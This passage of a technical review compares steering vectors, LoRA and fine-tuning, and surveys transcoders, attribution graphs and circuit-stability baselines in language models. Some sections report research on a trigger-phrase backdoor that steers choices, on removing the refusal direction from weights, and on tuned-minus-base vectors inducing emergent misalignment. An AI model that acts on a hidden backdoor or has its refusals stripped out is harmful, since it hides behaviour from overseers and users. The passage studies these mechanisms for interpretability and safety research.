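A rank-1 adapter always adds a multiple of b, whatever its training data, and only the size and sign depend on the input. We therefore learn nothing about it from finding that the added vectors are parallel. A higher-rank adapter can add vectors in many directions, so finding that they are parallel is informative. Even when the vectors are parallel, the update acts as a constant only if aᵀz, or its equivalent at higher rank, stays about the same across inputs.

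The adapter's location also matters. As with steering, a constant added to a head's values passes through attention unchanged, but the effect of a constant added to its queries depends on the text.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) find in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that, for small changes, steering the input of an MLP can imitate updates to its first matrices but not to its last one. Imitating updates to the last matrix requires steering after the MLP. Their steering method, which changes the residual stream after each block, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average. This doesn't show that a constant vector would do as well, because their definition of steering includes small trained modules whose output depends on the activation.

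### Out-of-context reasoning

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found LoRA updates that come close to the constant case. In out-of-context reasoning, a fine-tuned model uses information that its training data only implied. For example, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances between "City 12345" and real cities, then asked it which city "City 12345" was. In another task, the model learned to predict the outputs of an unnamed function and then had to describe the function. In a third, it learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, and then had to describe its attitude to risk.

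A rank-64 adapter in a single MLP worked at least as well as adapters in all layers. The researchers computed the difference this adapter made to the MLP's output for each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of differences had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter mostly used one dimension of the 64 available to it.

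This test shows that the differences share a common direction, but not that they are the same vector, because cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign. The researchers therefore averaged the differences into a single vector and added it to the original model at a fixed strength. On the function task, this worked about as well as the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well, so either the part of the update that varies with the input or the exact choice of direction evidently still matters.

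Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on all three tasks. For the city and function tasks, though, the researchers had to specify where to apply the constant vector, adding it only at the codename's tokens.

Retraining the vector from a different random seed produced one with low cosine similarity to the first. In an earlier experiment on risk-taking with the same model, a trained vector and one averaged from a LoRA adapter had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, although both worked. The three refusal vectors in the steering experiments also differed in direction but shared most of their circuits. Comparing directions is therefore a poor test of whether two interventions work the same way.

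Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoor, which made the model choose the risky option only if the prompt contained a trigger phrase. This seems to require an update that depends on the input. Yet a single vector, added to the last token of every prompt, got nearly 100% of new examples of this kind right. The likely explanation involves attention. The vector changes the last token's query so that it attends to the trigger if there is one. When the researchers reset the last token's queries in all layers to those of the original model, the backdoor stopped working. (Neither the vector nor LoRA made the model good at reporting that it had a backdoor.)

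Meral and colleagues derive a similar effect for image generators. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text, q the token's query, and d the dimension of the head. If all text keys shift by the same vector δ, and the queries and image keys stay fixed, then

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(qᵀδ/√d)

Tokens with different queries respond differently to the same shift, so a change in behaviour that appears only under some conditions is weak evidence that fine-tuning did something a constant vector could not.

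### Vectors trained with reinforcement learning

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trains steering vectors with the same kind of reward that developers use to improve reasoning, rather than extracting them from a tuned model. It tests them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of maths problems. Earlier work had found that vectors in every layer can match full fine-tuning. In this paper, no vector in a single layer matched vectors in all layers together when the model sampled its answers, but several did when the model always chose the most likely token.

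A vector in the last layer of Qwen achieved over half of the gain from full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and had a smaller effect.

The vector one layer earlier in Qwen worked both by changing the final logits directly and by changing the input to the last MLP. Its only important contribution to attention went through the values of one head. No single head played this role in Llama. So two models trained on the same task with the same kind of vector can differ in how the vector takes effect.

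A small intervention with these vectors produces much of the gain, but this does not establish that full fine-tuning works the same way. The researchers trained the vectors on the reward and did not compare their internal effects with those of a fully tuned model. One could test this in Qwen by checking whether the fully tuned model is also more likely to begin with "To", and how much accuracy it loses when forced to begin with another word.

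Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to a steering vector. Vectors from the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave its instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain that the tuned model got from its own vectors. In the opposite direction, the figure was 28%. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without steering.

### Where one vector falls short

A steering vector can reproduce the behaviour that researchers measure without reproducing the other effects of fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference between a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and its base model at layer 12. Adding this difference to the base model made it follow misleading hints on 87% of the test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. But without a hint, the steered model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

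An exploratory experiment from August 2026 shows a different kind of failure. It adapts the method behind function vectors, which transfers a task by copying attention-head activations from one prompt to another. The experiment instead copied the activations of 17 heads from the original Qwen 2.5 7B into a version fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. This raised the fine-tuned model's safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, compared with 30 for the original.

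Adding the average difference in activations between the tuned and original models to the original model, at a single layer, nearly eliminated its preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions. Its written answers changed much less. Two of 15 were unsafe, compared with one when a random vector was added and 12 in the tuned model. The experiment used one training run and very few questions, but it illustrates why logits alone can't establish that two interventions are equivalent.

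Vectors built in this way have worked better in other studies. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a bias in a model's activations, even on the first few tokens of random text. This bias reveals the subject, and adding it to a model's activations can steer the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that tuned-minus-base vectors can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. It adds vectors at the corresponding layers of the base model, so the single-layer vector in the medical experiment may have been too limited.

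The result also depends on how the vector is computed. In the image generator tuned for text rendering, the average difference in activations recovered only 21.5% of the gain, while the vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted to the model's output recovered 94.4%. So when an average difference fails, another constant vector might still work.

The same researchers found more convincing evidence of a limit when fine-tuning taught a generator to draw people it had never seen. Fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement for six fictional people, and a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered more. After reinforcement learning, an adapter of this size usually had no detectable advantage over a vector. This fits the idea that a constant vector can activate abilities a model already has but is less suited to adding new ones. But the training method also differed between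 the two cases, so new content may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Fine-tuning a model with steering built in

If fine-tuning and steering worked in the same way, training that restores a behaviour might simply cancel the steering that had suppressed it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first wrote the steering into the weights. A constant vector cannot be written into an ordinary weight matrix, so they used projection, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction d of length 1:

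h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

The same change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream is

W′ = W − ddᵀW

The researchers removed the refusal direction completely in three Llama models and only weakened it in the other two. In separate copies of the models, they strengthened a direction for brief answers. They then trained the models further, either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers.

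| Average over five models | Original | Steered | Steered, then SFT | Steered, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, which seems to have been enough to bring back much of the refusal behaviour. Brevity survived better on average, but one model lost it entirely. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the table doesn't show that RLHF preserves steering better in general.

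In all 20 runs, training reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights, even when the behaviour returned. Training changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but this change was nearly perpendicular to the pattern the edit had removed (cosine similarity 0.071). The amount of behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with how much of the original strength along d returned.

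Glass and colleagues suggest that the models learned another way to refuse. This is plausible, but they did not trace the new circuit or remove the refusal direction again to see whether the restored refusals depend on it. Either way, training can cancel steering's effect on behaviour without reversing the change to the weights, so developers need to test the behaviour again after any further training.

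### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can freely choose both the strength of a steering vector and the length of training. If one intervention is stronger than the other, it can look more disruptive for that reason alone.

In an invented example, three edges, A, B and C, score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the original model. The circuit contains the two highest-scoring edges, A and B. A steering vector of strength α adds 0.1α to C's score and leaves the others unchanged. Fine-tuning in this example has the same effect as steering with α = 2.

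| Intervention | Refusal rate | Score of C | Circuit | Jaccard index | Sum of absolute differences, relative to the old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 95% | 0.4 | A, B | 1 | 0.125 |
| Steering, α = 2 | 95% | 0.4 | A, B | 1 | 0.125 |
| Steering, α = 4 | 99% | 0.6 | A, C | 0.33 | 0.25 |

A researcher who happened to choose α = 4 would conclude that steering rewires the circuit and fine-tuning does not. They couldn't detect the mistake from the refusal rates, which are similar because neither can rise much further. Matching the interventions at a moderate strength is therefore better, as is matching them by a measure that doesn't level off, such as the logit difference. Researchers can adjust α on separate prompts until the steered model matches the tuned one, then report the circuit change at several strengths and training checkpoints.

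Strength mattered in the preference results for image generators, where the average-difference vectors gained 0.952 points and the fitted ones 1.416. When Meral and colleagues scaled the average-difference vectors to the same length as the fitted ones, the gain rose to 1.231, so length alone accounted for 60% of the gap. In the experiment on misleading hints, the vector had a stronger effect than fine-tuning, so part of the lost accuracy might also come from steering too strongly.

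The comparison must also use the same prompts, metric and reference run for both models. The reference run could use either a corrupted prompt or the original model on the same text. Cheng and colleagues' metric for steering compares the tokens that the steered and unsteered models prefer, but a fine-tuned model may prefer different ones. A fair comparison would therefore fix the text and the pair of tokens at each position in advance.

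Finally, for a fair comparison, both interventions must be able to act on the same layers. A steering vector added at layer 15 cannot affect edges between earlier layers, but full fine-tuning can. Counting changes across the whole network would therefore make fine-tuning look more widespread, even if the two had the same effect from layer 15 onwards. Comparing only the later edges helps, but fine-tuning may also have changed the weights in those layers.

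The single-layer adapters from the out-of-context reasoning experiments avoid this problem. Researchers could replace such an adapter with its average vector v in the same MLP, adjust the strength of v until the two versions of the model behave alike, and use EAP-IG to score every later edge in both. All other weights would be identical. If v keeps its original strength, any difference between the two sets of scores must therefore come from e(z), the part of the update that depends on the input.

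## Can graphs of learned features show what changed?

Most of the circuits compared so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Such a circuit can stay the same even when its components carry different information. Suppose a developer edits a model's weights so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The same MLPs might still supply the tower's location, and the same heads might still copy it to the end of the sentence, with "Rome" in place of "Paris". The circuit would have the same nodes and edges, and its edge scores might hardly change. To see this kind of change, researchers need smaller nodes, each with a recognisable topic or function.

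Single MLP neurons are small enough to use as nodes in a graph, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

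A transcoder imitates an MLP layer, but with a wider middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each of these units is a feature. In the notation of Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training transcoders,

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to the MLP, z contains the feature activations, σ sets most of them to zero, and m̂ is the estimate of the MLP's output m. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

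Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. These interpretations need some caution, because in a study cited by Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders scored well on several such tests even though their feature directions had barely moved from random starting values.

A concept that persists through many layers appears as a separate feature in each layer's transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones:

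m̂(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k), summed over k ≤ ℓ

In an example about capital cities, using a cross-layer transcoder instead of one transcoder per layer reduced the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The cross-layer version can also hide real steps. With one transcoder per layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

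No transcoder reproduces the MLPs exactly. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts (they had left out the easiest ones). For a given prompt, they therefore add the missing part back as an error node:

ε = m − m̂

They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the same output on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. A source feature s with activation a_s contributes a_s · w(s→t) to a later feature t, where w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between them. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits.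 Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what heads copy between positions but not why they attend to those positions.

To find a node's influence on the output, researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the weights along each path from the node to the output and add up the products.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace influence back past them. Two scores measure how much of the graph this affects. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

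Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and that feature gets 90% of its input from a token and 10% from another error node. Completeness is then 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and it would fall further with each extra step. Draye and colleagues report typical values of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

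Even a graph with high scores is only a hypothesis about how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to feature activations in the real model and in the substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released software for drawing these graphs for open models, also describes them as revealing a model's steps only "partially".

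### When the transcoder no longer fits

To compare a model before and after an intervention, researchers need to match the nodes of two graphs. The simplest way is to use the same transcoder for both. But the transcoder learned to imitate the original model, so a difference between the graphs may come from the model or from a transcoder that no longer fits it.

The problem is easiest to see when an edit changes a single MLP. For an input h, let Δ(h) be the change in the MLP's output:

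m_new(h) = m_old(h) + Δ(h)

The transcoder's estimate m̂(h) depends only on h, so it stays the same, and

ε_new = ε_old + Δ(h)

So no feature changes at this layer, and the whole edit goes into the error node. Features change only in later layers, where the edit has altered the input. Each feature is a fixed function of the model's activations, so these changes reflect real changes in them. But a feature may no longer mean what it did before, because unfamiliar activations can switch it on for reasons unrelated to its usual topic. A later MLP that has also changed may no longer respond to its input as the transcoder predicts.

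### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, use a single factual edit to find the features related to a fact. They work with Gemma 2 2B and a published cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. Their main example goes as follows:

1. Edit the fact. MEMIT, a method for direct weight editing, makes a low-rank change to the MLPs in layers 3 to 10. The model then says that the Eiffel Tower is located in the city of Rome.
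2. Build an attribution graph for the same prompt in the original and edited models, using the same transcoder.
3. For each feature at each token position, calculate the relative change in activation, δ = (a_after − a_before) / max(a_after, a_before). A value of 1 means that the feature has newly appeared, and −1 means that it has disappeared. Also calculate ΔI, which is the feature's influence on "Rome" in the edited graph minus its influence on "Paris" in the original one.
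4. Run both models on prompts about other subjects that share the original answer, such as other sights in Paris. Take the 99th percentile of the activation changes on these prompts as a threshold, and keep only features that changed by more than this on the edited prompt.
5. Rank the remaining features by |δ| · |ΔI|, separately for those that became more active and those that became less active.
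6. Patch the top features in the original model. Those that appeared should raise the logit for "Rome", and those that disappeared should lower the logit for "Paris" when suppressed.

Many of the top features fit the edit. One feature that disappeared is most active on a phrase about the Louvre in Paris, and another on the events of 1789. The features that appeared include ones for Caesar and the legions, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes in Rome and Avignon. Friedman and Song conclude that the method finds both the names of the two cities and the knowledge surrounding them.

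The full lists also include features with less obvious links to the edit. Among the top 15 features that disappeared, some have strongest examples that mention Java, Philadelphia and Jerusalem. One feature that appeared was also in the top 15 for about half of the 25 edits examined, so it probably reflects the editing method rather than any particular fact. A simpler explanation for the Roman features is that a model about to say "Rome" may activate them, edited or not. The original model's graph for a sentence about the Colosseum would be a useful control, because features that appear only in the edited model's graph would be better candidates for what the edit changed.

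### How much of the difference is misfit?

In a test with 20 separate edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other subjects. For the Eiffel Tower edit, the replacement score was 0.49. Friedman and Song infer that error nodes account for what the transcoder can no longer model. This must be true at the first edited layer, because the layer's input has not changed and so the transcoder's output has not changed either.

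They also tried refitting the transcoder to the edited model, which hardly improved the scores. This was a weak test of refitting, because they trained the transcoder on general Wikipedia text and stopped once it predicted such text as well as the original transcoder had on the original model. A single edit barely affects the model's predictions on general text, so every run stopped at the first check, after 100 steps. Training on sentences about the edited fact would be a better test, although the features might then lose their original meanings.

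Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited graph were new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. If both figures describe a typical edit, the edited graph must have roughly 13 times as many features as the original, because the features they share make up 72.8% of the original graph but only 5.6% of the edited one. Moving one landmark seems unlikely to require so many new features. A more plausible explanation is that the transcoder switches on many features when it receives unfamiliar activations.

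The filter reduces the two shares to 14.0% and 3.2%, which makes the lists manageable, but it can't distinguish changes in the model from transcoder misfit. The threshold comes from prompts on which the transcoder still fits well, so features that activate because of misfit can easily exceed it.

Misfit could be much worse after ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes more than one fact. When Friedman and Song edited ten facts at once, the replacement score on edited prompts was 0.36, compared with 0.47 when they edited one. The score stayed near 0.35 for up to 1,000 edits.

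### What the patching tests support

Friedman and Song patched groups of features for 24 edits. As a baseline, they used the same number of features with the most influence on the relevant answer. The table shows the change in the answer's logit, relative to the average logit, for the top 5%.

| Test | Circuit-Diff ranking | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
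| Raise the new answer, with filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff is better than a plain influence ranking at finding features that promote the new answer. The influence ranking does as well or better for suppressing the old answer, and it requires only the original model's graph. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best patching strength and layer range for each group.

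These patches are applied to the original model, where the transcoder fits. They show that the selected features can push the original model towards "Rome", but not that the edited model relies on them. Suppressing the new features in the edited model and checking whether "Paris" returns would test that.

The researchers also compared six ways to rank the features. Four alternatives did about as well as the main score. The only score based purely on edges, which measures how much a feature's outgoing connections shift from some targets to others, did no better than random. MEMIT changes only MLPs, which both graphs replace with the same transcoder. A feature's connections can therefore shift between targets only because of changes in attention patterns, normalisation or which later features are active. The edges between features don't include the edit itself, so the score's failure is weak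 evidence about edge changes measured with EAP-IG, which runs the edited MLPs.

### Learning only the difference

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, train a new transcoder on the change that fine-tuning made. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from a larger model. At each layer, the adapter T learns the difference between the two MLPs:

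MLP_tuned(h) ≈ MLP_base(h) + T(h)

The researchers kept the base model's MLPs frozen, took all other weights (including attention) from the tuned model, and trained only T to match the tuned model's activations and outputs. This comes close to the direct explanation of a change that Ciaperoni and colleagues ask for. It also has far fewer active features, averaging 0.1 to 10 per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 in a typical transcoder.

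Without T, this hybrid model's most likely next token differed from the tuned model's 28.5% of the time. The adapters reduced this to between 9.2% and 13.6%, close to the 8.5% achieved by fine-tuning the MLPs directly on the same data. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters usually recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy, and the hybrid model's answers with them were as long as the tuned model's.

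The hybrid showed little sign of long reasoning, so the changes to attention alone cannot produce it. They may still be necessary, because the adapters always ran with the tuned model's attention. Combining the base model's attention with the tuned MLPs would test whether they are.

A language model classified a sample of 7,000 adapter features using the texts that activate them. It labelled only 8.6% as related to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects and 48% as related to general language. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the training's effect may come from knowledge of technical subjects. But the number of features is a poor measure of their effect, as the study's own results on hesitation show.

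Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then reconsider. In one example, the adapter model had found the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, but its most likely next word was "Wait". The attribution graph for this word contains only adapter features, tokens and output logits, and treats the base model as the medium that connects them. The largest contributions came from features that promote hesitation words. Some of these depended on "template" features, which respond to the formatting at the start of the conversation. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no features that check the answer.

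To test this explanation, the researchers selected 4,812 features that promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", and 811 template features. They removed these features from the adapter or added them to the hybrid. The table shows how often "wait" occurred per 1,000 tokens.

| Features | Removed from the full adapter | Added to the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | near 0 |
| Template only | – | 0.2 |
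| Hesitation only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 8.2 |

Removing features that promote "wait" unsurprisingly makes the word rarer. The last column is more informative because the two groups together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as expected from the graph. Adding or removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

Removing both groups, which make up 2.4% of all adapter features, also cut the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a set of competition maths problems. The researchers then suppressed the same features in the real tuned model, which also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. This result is better evidence about the tuned model than the graph alone, because the graph describes the adapter model.

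### Following the strength of a steering vector

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so researchers can use the same transcoder with and without it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this to study a model's reports of injected thoughts. The experimenters add a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The model answers yes in about 39% of trials when the vector is added at layer 37, and never without a vector.

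To find the features responsible, the paper increases the steering strength s from zero to its full value. The importance of a feature with activation A is

importance = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds

where L is the target, for example the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and ΔL is its total change. The factor ∂A/∂s measures how strongly the feature responds to steering, and ∂L/∂A measures how strongly it affects the answer. A feature scores highly only if both are large at the same strengths. If we add up the importance of all residual-stream features at a layer after the steering point and include the reconstruction error, we get 1, the whole effect. Edges use the same integral with one more factor, the effect of the earlier feature on the later one.

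Integrating over s serves the same purpose as averaging the gradients in Cheng and colleagues' edge scores. At full steering strength, a feature that steering has switched off doesn't respond to small changes, so its gradient there is zero even if switching it off changed the answer.

The most prominent transcoder feature in the "bread" graph behaves much like this. It is in layer 45, responds to text just before an emphatic "no", and becomes less active as steering gets stronger. Resetting 200 features that promote "no" to their unsteered values reduced the rate of "yes" answers from 39.5% to 10.1%. So the features that matter most here are ones that steering suppresses.

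The paper also compares two steering graphs. The experimenters trained an additional vector, always present, that raised the rate of correct "yes" answers by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts. With this vector, the feature in layer 45 became less important and late layers contributed more for all 28 concepts tested. The weights were the same for both graphs, so they can't explain the difference. But the added vectors may produce activations unlike those in the transcoder's training data.

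The paper applies the instruction-tuned model's transcoder to the base model, where it may again fit poorly because the weights differ. The feature in layer 45 responds to steering much more weakly in the base model, and the paper interprets this as evidence that later training developed the mechanism. A poor fit could also weaken the response. An experiment that needs no transcoder gives the paper's interpretation stronger support. Replacing the output of the whole MLP in layer 45 with its unsteered average reduced "yes" answers from 39.0% to 24.2% in the tuned model, whereas no single layer stood out in the base model.

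### What each method holds fixed

The three methods keep different things the same, which determines what a difference in their graphs can mean.

| | Circuit-Diff | Transcoder adapters | Steering attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | MLPs in layers 3 to 10 change | Base MLPs stay fixed; all other weights come from the tuned model | All stay fixed |
| Transcoder | Trained on the original model | Trained on the change in the MLPs | Trained on the model under study |
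| What varies | The stored fact | The adapter's features | The steering strength |
| Main source of error | The edit goes partly into error nodes | Changes to attention have no features | Strong steering produces unfamiliar activations |

An adapter feature and a feature in a steering graph are not directly comparable, because the first describes something that training added to an MLP, while the second describes how the existing MLPs respond to the steering vector. If fine-tuning had changed the MLPs' inputs but not their weights, a transcoder adapter would have nothing to learn. Gupta and colleagues found something similar in attention heads, whose weights explained little of the change in behaviour.

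The single-layer LoRA adapters from the experiments on out-of-context reasoning are again a good choice for directly comparing steering and fine-tuning, because neither the adapter nor the constant vector that replaces it changes the weights in later layers. A transcoder trained on the original model would therefore apply equally well to both from the next layer onwards, except where one of them produces more unusual activations. Researchers could check for this by comparing the size of the error nodes in the two graphs.

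## How different do two circuits look when nothing has changed?

Two circuits extracted from the same unchanged model usually differ, because each is an estimate based on a limited number of prompts and many choices of method. The overlap between such repeated extractions is a null baseline. A comparison of circuits from before and after an intervention is evidence that the circuit changed only if their overlap is clearly lower than this baseline.

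### Why repeated extractions differ

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that an edge doesn't have a single effect. Patching it changes the output by a different amount for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts. The quantity of interest is the average over all the prompt pairs that represent the task:

μ(e) = average of S(e, x, x′)

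S(e, x, x′) is the effect of patching edge e, with x as the clean prompt and x′ as the corrupted one. Researchers have only a sample of such pairs, so they estimate μ(e) by averaging S over the sample, then apply a rule to decide which edges to keep.

Méloux and his colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately for each prompt pair to see how much an edge's effect varies. The standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean. With EAP, a gradient-based estimate of the same effect, it was often larger than the mean, so the estimate adds noise of its own.

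Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but slowly. If the standard deviation equals the mean, a sample of 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. Suppose the last edge to enter a circuit has a true score of 0.100 and the next one has a true score of 0.097. With a standard error of about 0.010 on each, the two edges are almost equally likely to end up in the circuit. Edges that score far above the cut-off will stay in, so we should expect circuits found from different samples of prompts to share a stable core and differ in the edges near the cut-off.

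### Overlap between repeated extractions

Méloux and colleagues measured this instability in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed), extracted a circuit from each with EAP-IG, and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrased ones. They used the Mary and John task, subject–verb agreement, and a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt.

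| Model and task | Bootstrapped prompts | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Mary and John | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B, later year | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Mary and John | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
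| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The researchers tentatively suggest a bootstrap average of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches it. Pandere and colleagues found edge overlaps of 0.39 to 0.61 between base and instruction-tuned models. Half of the bootstrap figures in the table are no higher, although each comes from a single unchanged model. The models, tasks and circuit sizes differ, so these figures can't serve as a baseline for that study, but they show that it needs one to tell how much of the difference comes from instruction tuning.

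Bootstrapping gives much lower overlaps than new prompts do, which is odd because resampling a dataset should, in theory, cause about as much variation as drawing a fresh one of the same size. The circuits also differ in quality. For Llama 3.2 1B on the Mary and John task, the bootstrapped circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts. The two experiments therefore probably differ in more than how the prompts were drawn, so the table is better evidence that instability is common than it is for ranking the sources of variation.

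Some of the lowest overlaps come from very small circuits. In a further test on the instruction-tuned Llama, the researchers kept the data fixed and changed the extraction settings, which produced circuits of between 3 and 33 edges. In circuits this small, a single edge can change the Jaccard index a lot. For example, two seven-edge circuits that share six edges score 6/8, or 0.75. The lowest value, 0.07, comes from a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit that share one edge. Both are for the Mary and John task, on which none of the circuits matched the model's prediction on more than 31% of prompts. Circuits that reproduce so little of the behaviour may well be less stable than faithful ones.

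Results for GPT-2 small on the later-year task are more encouraging. The researchers produced 330 circuits by varying the sample, the scoring method, the way of averaging scores, the kind of patch and the pruning rule all at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, so every circuit left out the same 98.6% or so of the edges. The circuits varied in which of the 464 they included. About half of these edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only 44 appeared in at least half. The most frequent, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

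This concentration also affects how much overlap to expect by chance. Two circuits of 100 edges drawn at random from all 32,491 would have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.002, compared with about 0.12 if they were drawn from the 464 edges that the methods ever select. Random edges from the whole model are therefore a very weak comparison, because almost any two circuits from the same method will overlap more than those edges would.

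The circuits also depend on how the prompts are corrupted. When the researchers added random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits changed with the amount of noise. Some of these changes may be real, since the corrupted prompt partly defines the task.

### The same task with rarer words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this kind of baseline to the claim that a model uses different circuits for common and rare words. The model's task is to copy a sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", it should predict "D". The experimenters sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models. For each band, they drew three independent samples of words and extracted a circuit for each sample. They did the same for a control group of words drawn from all four bands. Across five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,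 this gave 75 circuits.

The circuits come from ACDC, a method that patches edges one at a time and removes each edge if patching it barely changes the output. The table shows the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same band and for pairs from different bands. The last column is the average difference (1 minus the Jaccard index) within a band divided by the average difference between bands.

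| Model | Same band, new sample | Different bands | Share of the difference also found within a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 86% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

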